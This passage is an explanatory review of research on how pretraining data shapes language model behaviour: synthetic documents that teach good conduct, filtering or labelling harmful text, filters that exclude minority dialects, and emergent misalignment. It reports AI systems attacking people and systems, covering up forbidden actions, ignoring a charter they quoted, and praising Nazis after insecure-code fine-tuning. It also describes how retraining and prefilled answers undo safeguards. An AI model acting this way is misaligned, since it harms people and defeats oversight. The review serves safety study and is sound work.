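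Other results from the same study are more direct evidence against the idea that explanations can replace examples. The charter has seven clauses, and the team demonstrated only five of them in the later training. On the other two, a model that had read about the charter complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller still when the team removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. Some models reasoned in writing about the charter, occasionally quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

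Baines and colleagues used one invented world for most of these experiments, usually with a single training run per condition, and they expect that leading developers have better methods. But OpenAI's researchers also had trouble when they followed up the work on self-fulfilling misalignment in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). As Baines and colleagues summarise it, the effects tended to disappear once models had learned to reason in post-training, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

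*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of tests. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when people tried to undo them. This supports adding realistic situations to the training data, but it doesn't show that documents describing good behaviour would have the same effect.

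Anthropic's models still misbehave. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what goes on inside models, writes that the company increasingly needs such work to explain misconduct, catch it as it happens and predict how training will shape a model's alignment.

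These incidents are consistent with the statement by Kutasov and colleagues that their techniques were not enough on their own. But Anthropic has used their methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, so the methods evidently leave serious gaps. We can't tell from these incidents alone how the same models would have behaved without the added data. For now, it is sensible to add examples and explanations of good conduct, but a low score on a blackmail test is a poor reason to relax other safeguards.

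### Side effects of teaching a good value

Training a model on one value can also change how it acts on others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which making models more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Data chosen to teach kindness can therefore make a model less truthful. Later sections describe other cases in which narrow data had broad effects.

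Liu and colleagues tried to predict such side effects before training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained models on one value at a time, and measured how often each model then sided with the other values in moral conflicts. If a model sided with some value in a share *a* of cases before training and *a′* afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rose, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

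A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because training closed half the remaining gap. A fall from 60% to 45% gives −0.25.

Comparing a model's internal activity while it applied each value predicted these effects much better than comparing written descriptions of the values, which assumes that values with similar descriptions will rise and fall together. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.45 for internal activity and 0.05 for descriptions, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. Any method that assumes two values affect each other equally could reach at most about 0.89, so predictions from internal activity are useful but far from reliable.

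They also trained a model on 64 sets of six values. The resulting models tended to keep to their values better under pressure when those values produced similar internal activity. A curator could use these measurements to find values that might conflict, but would still have to test the trained model. Values can also fit together well without being good, as greed and ruthlessness probably would.

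### Whether invented documents are honest

Training a model on false reports seems a self-defeating way to teach it honesty. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues used include news articles and research papers about things AI systems never did. A model that takes them as fact may overestimate how well AI systems have behaved, and might then trust another AI, or reassure a user, when it shouldn't.

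The animal study has a more serious version of this problem. One of its templates begins with "Recent Berkeley research revealed" and claims that empathy for non-human beings arises by itself in any AI system trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. It then adds a further claim, supposedly confirmed by an institution picked at random from a list. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective at increasing compassion, so the false authority helped make the data effective. The documents also consistently link concern for welfare to greater efficiency. A farmer who asked the resulting model whether larger cages would reduce her profits might get a comforting but false answer.

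Kutasov and colleagues considered a related risk from the format of the training data. They turned documents about the constitution into conversations in which the assistant gave the same information. Models trained on the conversations remembered less and made more things up than models trained on the documents. Their explanation is that documents are a normal source of new facts for a model, but when an assistant in the training data asserts facts the model hasn't seen before, the model may learn that assistants invent things. Using documents may avoid teaching that habit, but the documents themselves can still be false.

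Developers can avoid most of the problem by being open about whether a text is fiction or fact. The stories Kutasov and colleagues used were clearly fictional and still reduced misconduct. A document can also truthfully explain what a company wants its model to do and why. A curator who wants a model to care about animals can write truthfully that hens suffer in cramped cages and that better housing often costs more. An experiment comparing labelled fiction with fake reports of the same length would show how much influence, if any, a developer loses by being honest. Until someone runs it, developers have little excuse for attributing invented findings to real universities.

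## Removing harmful material or keeping it

A developer who adds stories of good conduct to the training data still has to decide what to do with the weapons instructions, racist abuse and scams already in it. Some researchers would remove material that teaches a model what it shouldn't do. They argue that if a model was never trained on instructions for making a virus more infectious, nobody can trick it into providing them. Others would keep the harmful text and correct the model's behaviour later, because they think a model needs examples of wrongdoing to recognise and avoid it.

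For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. Removing toxic documents, such as those with insults or threats, made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at answering questions and at recognising toxicity, a skill that platforms need if they use models to moderate comments. Filtering for "quality" improved performance but increased toxic output. Books were the most readable source in the data and also the most toxic.

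### How toxic text could make a model easier to correct

The case for keeping harmful text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from how models store concepts. Inside a language model, a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. Models learn more concepts than they have dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure a concept's "entanglement" by its largest overlap with any other concept:

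E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is an arrow of length 1. E is 0 when the arrow is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them.

Overlap affects how well developers can correct a model by steering it, which means shifting its internal activity along one direction while it writes. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for slang. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity then also pushes it 8 units away from slang. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push moves it only 2 units away from slang, so the developer can push harder without changing much else.

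To see how entanglement depends on data, the researchers trained a tiny model to store 12 patterns in four dimensions and made some of the patterns rare. The rare patterns were more entangled, and adding more examples of them lowered their entanglement towards the average of about 0.8. A likely reason is that confusing a rare pattern with another rarely increases the model's training loss, so training does little to separate them.

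They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a share of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, that ranged from 0 to 25%. Simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the 25% model than from that of the clean one. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more parts of the model reached high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the 30 best parts.

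The table shows how toxic the models' own writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100. ToxiGen prompts include hostile statements about minorities, and RealToxicityPrompts are unfinished texts that tend to draw out abuse. The last column measures how badly each model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
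| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With weak steering, it was clearly less toxic than the clean model, with almost no damage to its next-token predictions. Strong steering nearly eliminated its toxicity on ToxiGen, but reduced the probability it assigned to the correct next token to about 54% of the earlier value, on average. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since these did similar damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen and slightly more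 toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

Some ordinary post-training also worked better on the 4chan model. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it scored 13.0 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29.7 for the clean model. After training on example dialogues, the gap was much smaller (25.8 against 28.0). Automated attacks on the strongly steered models succeeded for 38.5% of 200 harmful requests with the 4chan model and 46% with the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance. Steered models became more toxic again when the 4chan share rose above 10%.

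We can't infer much about large models from these results. The experiment used at most 26 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Olmo 3 used. A filter that misses even a little abuse would leave a great deal of it in a pool as large as Olmo 3's, and a large model might learn the concept of abuse well enough from what remains. If so, adding more wouldn't help. Steering works only while the developer controls the model, because anyone who downloads it can turn the steering off and get the more toxic version.

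### Removing dangerous knowledge

The best evidence for removal concerns dangerous scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep knowledge of biological weapons out of a model that anyone can download and retrain. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

The filter began with a list of key terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. It flagged any document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. The strict version deleted every flagged document. The milder version did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

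The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder version, where models couldn't compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also showed no clear loss of ability outside biology.

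O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of text about risky biology. The filtering remained effective for 10,000 training steps, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added in post-training within a few hundred. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a harmful topic comes up. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

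This resistance is impressive, but 10,000 steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined group could go much further. O'Brien and colleagues think such a group would find good training material harder to get than computing power, since the makers of the original test spent over $200,000 on their data and questions. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt, and the filtered models answered well when given an abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence withstood retraining and supplied text together.

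Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by marking individual tokens instead of deleting whole documents. If a farming article mentions a disease in one sentence, the rest of the article can still be used for training. The marked tokens either stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them, or are replaced with a blank. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology.

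When medical tokens were replaced with blanks, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, though Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn from the few examples a filter misses.

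A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. When asked common health questions, the filtered models gave answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Useless answers are acceptable when the user is trying to make a weapon, but they are dangerous to someone who is ill. A developer would therefore still have to train the model to decline.

Rathi and Radford found that the model trained on text with blanks was easier to teach to refuse health questions than the unfiltered model, even though it didn't know the subject. After refusal training, it declined new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

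Later work suggests that removal alone may not be the best way to keep a model from learning harmful material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the main training data but also regularly trained the model to predict such text worse. At a billion parameters, undoing this took over 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. The method requires harmful text to train against, so developers may still need to store material they don't want a model to learn.

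### Knowledge and dispositions

Removing text about dangerous biology worked, while removing abusive text seems to have made models harder to correct. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what the developer is trying to remove. Knowledge of how to alter a virus is precise and comes from a small number of documents. A disposition, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, needs no special facts, so a model trained only on polite text still has the vocabulary to insult someone.

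In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model only on text with the safest score. After safety training and then harmless training on maths problems, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on everything. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also found that training only on safe text produced the least safe base models. The two teams overlap heavily and used the same kind of model, so the second result isn't independent confirmation of the first. But O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on models from the first study and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to corrupt.

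The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly states that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

However, removing text can change dispositions too. In the table above, the clean model was less toxic than the 4chan model until someone steered them. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) traces toxic output to individual training tokens and suppresses their influence during training, which reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices by filtering out text about AI. Removal therefore weakens a bad disposition, but it can leave the model worse at recognising the behaviour, which shows up when someone tries to correct or attack the model.

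Removing knowledge can also fail when the model can infer what was removed. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) tested this in an invented medical world. Models could learn that a drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but were not supposed to name a drug when someone asked how to cause heart failure. The researchers removed every example of such answers from the training data. The model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when an attacker wrote the first words of its reply, and 43.2% of the time after further training on harmless data. It had learned what each drug causes and could use that to name a drug that causes a given condition. Removing the side effects as well brought these rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

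The distinction between knowledge and dispositions is useful but incomplete, because a developer also has to consider whether a model could regain a harmful ability from the text left after filtering. A complicated laboratory procedure is hard to reconstruct, but a model may be able to infer a harmful use of a common medicine directly from its safety leaflet.

The self-harm forum contains both kinds of material. Descriptions of methods are knowledge, while responding well to distress is closer to a disposition and depends on training on distress expressed in people's own words. A token filter could leave out the methods and let the model learn from the pleas around them. The filter wouldn't make it fairer to use the posts without permission, and the model might still infer some methods from ordinary medical text.

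### Labelling and rewriting harmful text

Developers can also keep harmful text and label it. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues put notes such as "This is a non-toxic post" before some training samples. When they put the same kind of note before a prompt, the probability of a toxic continuation fell by about 61%, whereas filtering out the toxic samples reduced it by 17%. The labelled models were also slightly better than unlabelled ones at detecting bias.

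In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept harmful text in the training data and labelled each sentence as good or bad. They then prompted the trained model with the "good" label. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. They argued that filtering out everything objectionable would make models less capable and possibly less robust, whereas a model trained on labelled text can learn from bad text without imitating it.

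Both studies used small models; Korbak's had 124 million parameters. Users can also misuse labels, because anyone who can choose the label can ask for the harmful version. Prabhumoye and colleagues even included training notes that told the model to continue a text "in a toxic manner". This risk may be acceptable if the company controls every prompt, but labels are a poor safeguard for a model anyone can download.

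Maini and colleagues combined labels with rewriting. They had another model rewrite moderately harmful pages with context and warnings, and turn the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They then turned those refusals into articles with a moral lesson. Adding the rewritten pages to the safe text cut compliance with harmful requests from 43.8% to 33.6%. Adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

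Finally, they scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. While the model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. This reduced compliance to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tag only after pretraining.

Maini and colleagues conclude that "safety is not about censorship", but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. They added each ingredient on top of the previous ones, so we can't tell whether the refusals and moral lessons would have worked just as well without the rewritten pages. If they would have, most of the benefit would come from adding good examples rather than from keeping bad ones in a milder form.

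Rewriting can also remove important facts. One page in Maini and colleagues' dataset described postcards of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and said that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child about "a very painful part of our history". The excerpt they print leaves out the town, the date and the souvenir trade. A model should learn that lynching was wrong, but people's willingness to buy pictures of it is one of the most important facts on the page. Keeping the original and adding a short historical note would preserve more. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes an attempt to rewrite toxic text while preserving its meaning, and reports much less toxicity but slightly worse writing.

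Timing also matters. Sam and colleagues trained models on safe text first, then introduced the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% usually produced the safest models. With warning tags and the special search procedure, starting at 0% was best, and early tagging also made the model's internal activity for safe and harmful text easier to tell apart. The effect of timing is hard to isolate because models that started later also saw less of the new data. But safety didn't consistently rise with the amount of new data, so quantity can't fully explain the results.

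Li, Tang and colleagues trained a model to check its own output. They split their pretraining text into short segments and inserted a label, "safe" or "unsafe", after each one. The finished model adds these labels as it writes and stops when it produces "unsafe". In the invented medical world, this cut the rate of harmful answers to 7.6% when attackers wrote the first words of the answer and 2.2% after retraining on harmless data, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 75%. Rewriting the harmful examples as warnings had been worse than deleting them, with rates of 43% and 62% in the same two tests.

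The self-checks also worked on a more realistic model, but only while the developer controlled how people retrained and ran it. Without that control, deliberately harmful retraining raised the rate of unsafe answers from 7% to 79.5%. Self-checks therefore suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers. For a model that anyone can download, removing the most dangerous knowledge is still the better protection, because users can't disable it the way they can disable self-checks.

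### What could settle the disagreement

No study has compared all these methods under the same conditions. The studies of knowledge used different models, filters and tests from the studies of dispositions, so the evidence for distinguishing the two comes from experiments that differ in many other ways.

A better experiment would train models of the same size on the same pool of data and vary only the handling of two kinds of material, such as dangerous biology and abusive conversation. For each kind, one model would be trained with the original text, one without it, one with a labelled version and one with a rewritten version. All would get the same post-training and the same number of added refusal examples. The researchers would then test each model's knowledge, recognition of harm and behaviour, and how these change after hostile retraining or with access to a search engine.

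If O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing harmful material should work better for biology, and keeping it should work better for abuse. If removal worked better for both, the case for keeping toxic text would seem to apply only to small models. The experiment should also use several model sizes, because the benefits of filtering and of toxic data might change differently as models grow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that experiments on pretraining data are expensive, prone to error and slow to give results.

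Filtering is already used outside language models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether the findings from language models apply to biological ones, and tests this by training protein models of several sizes.

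*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether models can develop unsafe abilities from data that a real filter has approved, as they did in the invented medical world. It also asks whether filtering can work when harmful and useful abilities are hard to separate. Computer security is the hardest case, because someone who repairs a flaw in a hospital's software often needs to understand how an attacker would exploit it. Experiments could measure how much defensive skill a model loses for each attack it can no longer carry out.

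## Filters that exclude the groups they are meant to protect

Developers filter out abusive text partly to protect the people it targets, such as gay people and ethnic minorities. But members of these groups also write about themselves, sometimes in the same words their abusers use, and a filter that can't distinguish the two uses removes both. As with Hagendorff's guesses about people's traits, a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one small group.

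### How the mistakes arise

Word lists ignore who is speaking, so they treat a slur the same way whether it comes from a Black speaker among friends or from a racist.

Classifiers can learn mistakes from their labelled training examples. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this happens. Crowd workers often don't know African American English, a variety with its own grammar ("he be driving"), and misjudge it as toxic. And because a lot of abuse targets minorities, words like "gay" and "Muslim" are common in text labelled toxic, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

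In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model on strictly filtered text. An automatic classifier still rated some of the model's output as probably toxic, and 30.2% of that output contained the word "gay". Human raters disagreed with most of the classifier's highest scores.

Filters for "quality", which don't screen for abuse, often keep pages that resemble Wikipedia, books or news. They therefore exclude the most text by people who write least like journalists and encyclopaedia editors.

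### The word list behind C4

The best-known measurement concerns C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019. Its makers deleted every page containing a word from a list originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million pages, but about a fifth of the text. The removed pages were on average three times as long as the rest, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

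When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read a small sample of these and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay". Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

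The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of a pool, and the list removes 42% of it and 6.2% of everything else. Its new share is

0.01 × 0.58 / (0.01 × 0.58 + 0.99 × 0.938) ≈ 0.62%.

A second filter with the same bias would reduce the share to about 0.38% if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. Developers usually apply several filters in a row, so moderate biases can add up to a large one. The 1% is hypothetical. In the finished C4, only 0.07% of documents counted as African American English.

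These figures depend on a shaky method of detecting dialect. Dodge and colleagues couldn't know who had written each page, so they estimated its dialect with a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, combining each tweet's location with census data on race. They assigned each page the dialect with the highest probability under this model.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check pages that the same model had classified as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages classified with 50 to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those classified with at least 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

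The 42% therefore includes both real dialect and pages that happen to share some of its vocabulary. The direction of the bias is better established than its size. Deas and colleagues also used a second program, which looks for 17 grammatical constructions instead of typical words, and found that filtering with the word list made all 17 rarer.

### What counts as good writing

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, which let them compare similar kinds of writing from richer and poorer places.

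Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small. Doubling local house prices raised a school's average score by one percentage point, as did a rise of 17 points in the share of adults with degrees. Combined, the effects are larger. The regression predicts that a school will score about nine points higher than another if it has four times the local house prices, four times as many students, a share of adults with degrees 34 points higher and a rural share of the population 50 points lower. All the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location is a poor guide to its score.

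The filter also scored opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 points higher than those about food, and scored pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" five points lower. On the self-harm forum from the first section, almost every plea for help and every patient reply would lose those five points. The filter favored polished prose, but it failed to separate reliable news sites from unreliable ones.

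*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong et al., 2024) found similar patterns in DataComp, a collection of captioned web images. DataComp's developers used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption matched its image, and kept the top 30%. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect toxicity. Among images with a single face, software counted 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already underrepresented.

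The pattern has exceptions. Images classed as showing Black people passed more often than those classed as showing white people, and those classed as showing Asian people passed least often. The researchers' method guesses race and gender from faces, which is error-prone, and some websites may just have better captions than others.

### Scarce and misrepresented

Deas and colleagues looked for African American English in 12 text corpora, including several newer than C4. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in corpora meant for general training, and an even smaller share in one restricted to educational pages. They also tested 16 automated filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English.

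That result has a weakness because the test used pages that the tweet-based model had classified with at least 80% confidence, and the native speakers had found the dialect in less than a third of such pages in C4. Some of the filters may have been correctly rejecting lists of rappers' names. In a separate test on known sources, most filters favoured transcripts of real conversations over song lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, so changing the filters alone would add little everyday speech to a corpus.

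The African American English that remains in C4 can also misrepresent the people who speak it. Native speakers thought that 51% of the documents containing features of the dialect were probably not by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be by a human at all, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). About 12% of the documents classed as African American English overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers rated a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, though they hardly ever agreed on which ones.

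*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) ran seven filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men. It kept 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful but only 55% of sentences overall, so it was no substitute for a harm filter. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so part of the gap probably reflects pornography sites rather than writing about women in general.

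The gaps seem much larger in a 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues). Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the same word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people described as cisgender (not transgender). But leaving out the sentences that no filter flagged can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the list flags 50 of 1,000 sentences about each group, and the other filters flag 50 different sentences about the first group but only 15 about the second. The list then accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 77% of those about the second, even though it flags 5% of all sentences about each.

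Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged. The figure for ordinary flagged text could be lower, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

### Whether the models get worse

Filtering out a group's writing doesn't necessarily harm the group. Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained on data filtered this way "will perform poorly" for people with minority identities, but they didn't test this. There is good reason to doubt it for today's models, because even if only 0.07% of a pool the size of Olmo 3's were African American English, the model would still train on about 4 billion tokens of it. That may be plenty to learn a dialect that shares most of its words and grammar with other English, provided the text is genuine.

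Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on versions of it without the documents that a classifier scored as toxic. Filtering made the models worse at predicting every kind of text, but the loss was greater for tweets in African American English than for White-aligned tweets. The filtered models also predicted sentences about female actors less well than sentences about male actors, while the unfiltered model predicted both equally well. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents, far fewer than most harm filters keep.

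A model that predicts someone's words poorly can still answer that person well. Filtering also benefited speakers of African American English. When the models continued tweets in that dialect, human raters gave the output an average toxicity score of 0.11 without filtering and 0.02 with the strictest filter.

The tweets in African American English also scored as toxic more often, so the filtered models may have done worse on them because of the swearing and not the dialect. Xu and colleagues controlled for this by using only non-toxic tweets, in pairs that said the same thing in both varieties. They applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The methods that changed the model's predictions made them worse, especially for African American English. Crowd workers also found that the altered models went off topic more often when a prompt was in that dialect. This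 is closer to evidence that the models serve the dialect's speakers worse, but none of the four methods filters pretraining data. The closest one trains the model further on comments labelled non-toxic.

The best controlled evidence comes from a study of language filtering in image data. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained only on images with English captions to models trained on images from the whole web, with the captions translated into English. Every model used 10 billion training examples, and the researchers trained three of each kind to check that the differences weren't due to chance. Worldwide data raised accuracy on landmarks from 43.8% to 49.5%. On photographs of household objects, the English-only models were 32.5 percentage points less accurate for the poorest homes than for the richest, and worldwide data reduced this gap to 27.4 points.

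Worldwide data also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test made up mostly of Western images, from 70.4% to 68.2%. A developer who looked only at that test would conclude that the English filter was an improvement. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that extra web data does little for results on standard Western tests but helps on tests of cultural diversity, and that quality filters may reduce the cultural diversity of the data.

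So excluding a group's data leads to harm in image models when a large amount of it is missing. The same is plausible for language models, but the evidence comes from small, old systems. A convincing test would be to train a current model with and without a typical harm filter, then have speakers of the affected dialects use both versions for real tasks, such as asking about a medical bill.

### When inclusion harms

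Keeping more of a group's text doesn't always benefit the group. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting it without consent can increase privacy risks, and that poor examples can teach a model to caricature the group. They also cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that write in mainstream English. A developer should therefore aim for a model that understands African American English without imitating it.

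It can also be unclear whose views a text represents. One sentence in the 2026 audit advertises "call girls in Hyderabad" as professional and attractive. The annotators recommended keeping it, and one worried that sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. But an agency could easily have written the advertisement, and it doesn't describe what the women think of their work. A sex worker's own account of her job would be a much better reason to loosen a filter.

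### Remedies

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists at all. *Data Caricatures* reports that dropping the list from C4 raises the share of documents classed as African American English from 0.07% to 0.11%. It also brings back more text that native speakers considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce. Marking single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did with medical text, might be a better compromise, because one rude word would no longer exclude a whole page.

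Upsampling can restore a group's share. In the calculation above, giving the surviving dialect documents a weight of about 1.6 would bring them back to 1%. But upsampling would repeat whatever survived, including the lyrics and the advertisements.

Adding better text is difficult because there is little of it. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes further pretraining on 18 regional varieties of English from a research corpus that linguists had assembled. After cleaning, all 18 varieties totaled 19.9 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining.

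Pouget and colleagues had more success by training on worldwide data first and finishing with a short period on English captions. The resulting models matched the English-only ones on standard Western tests and did better on culturally diverse ones. Starting with English and adding worldwide data later did not close the gap. This suggests that developers should filter lightly in pretraining and save narrow selections for the end, at least when the aim is broad coverage. This approach is less suitable for dangerous knowledge, which developers want the model never to learn.

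Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found few attempts to reduce the harm that filters do to minorities. One exception was Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers tested its toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. Other developers could do the same. Before filtering the whole pool, they could also run the filter on a sample and pay speakers of each dialect to read a few hundred of the pages it removes. Relying on the tweet-based model alone would be a mistake, because it often confuses lists of rappers with dialect text.

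## When data teaches something other than what it says

Paying speakers of a dialect to read what a filter removes would catch many of its mistakes. But this check, like most of the methods described so far, assumes that a careful reader can tell from a document what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) argue that, contrary to common belief, a model trained on a chosen dataset sometimes learns something other than the behaviour its developers wanted. The evidence comes from insecure code, lists of numbers, and ordinary chat data selected for its quality.

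### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

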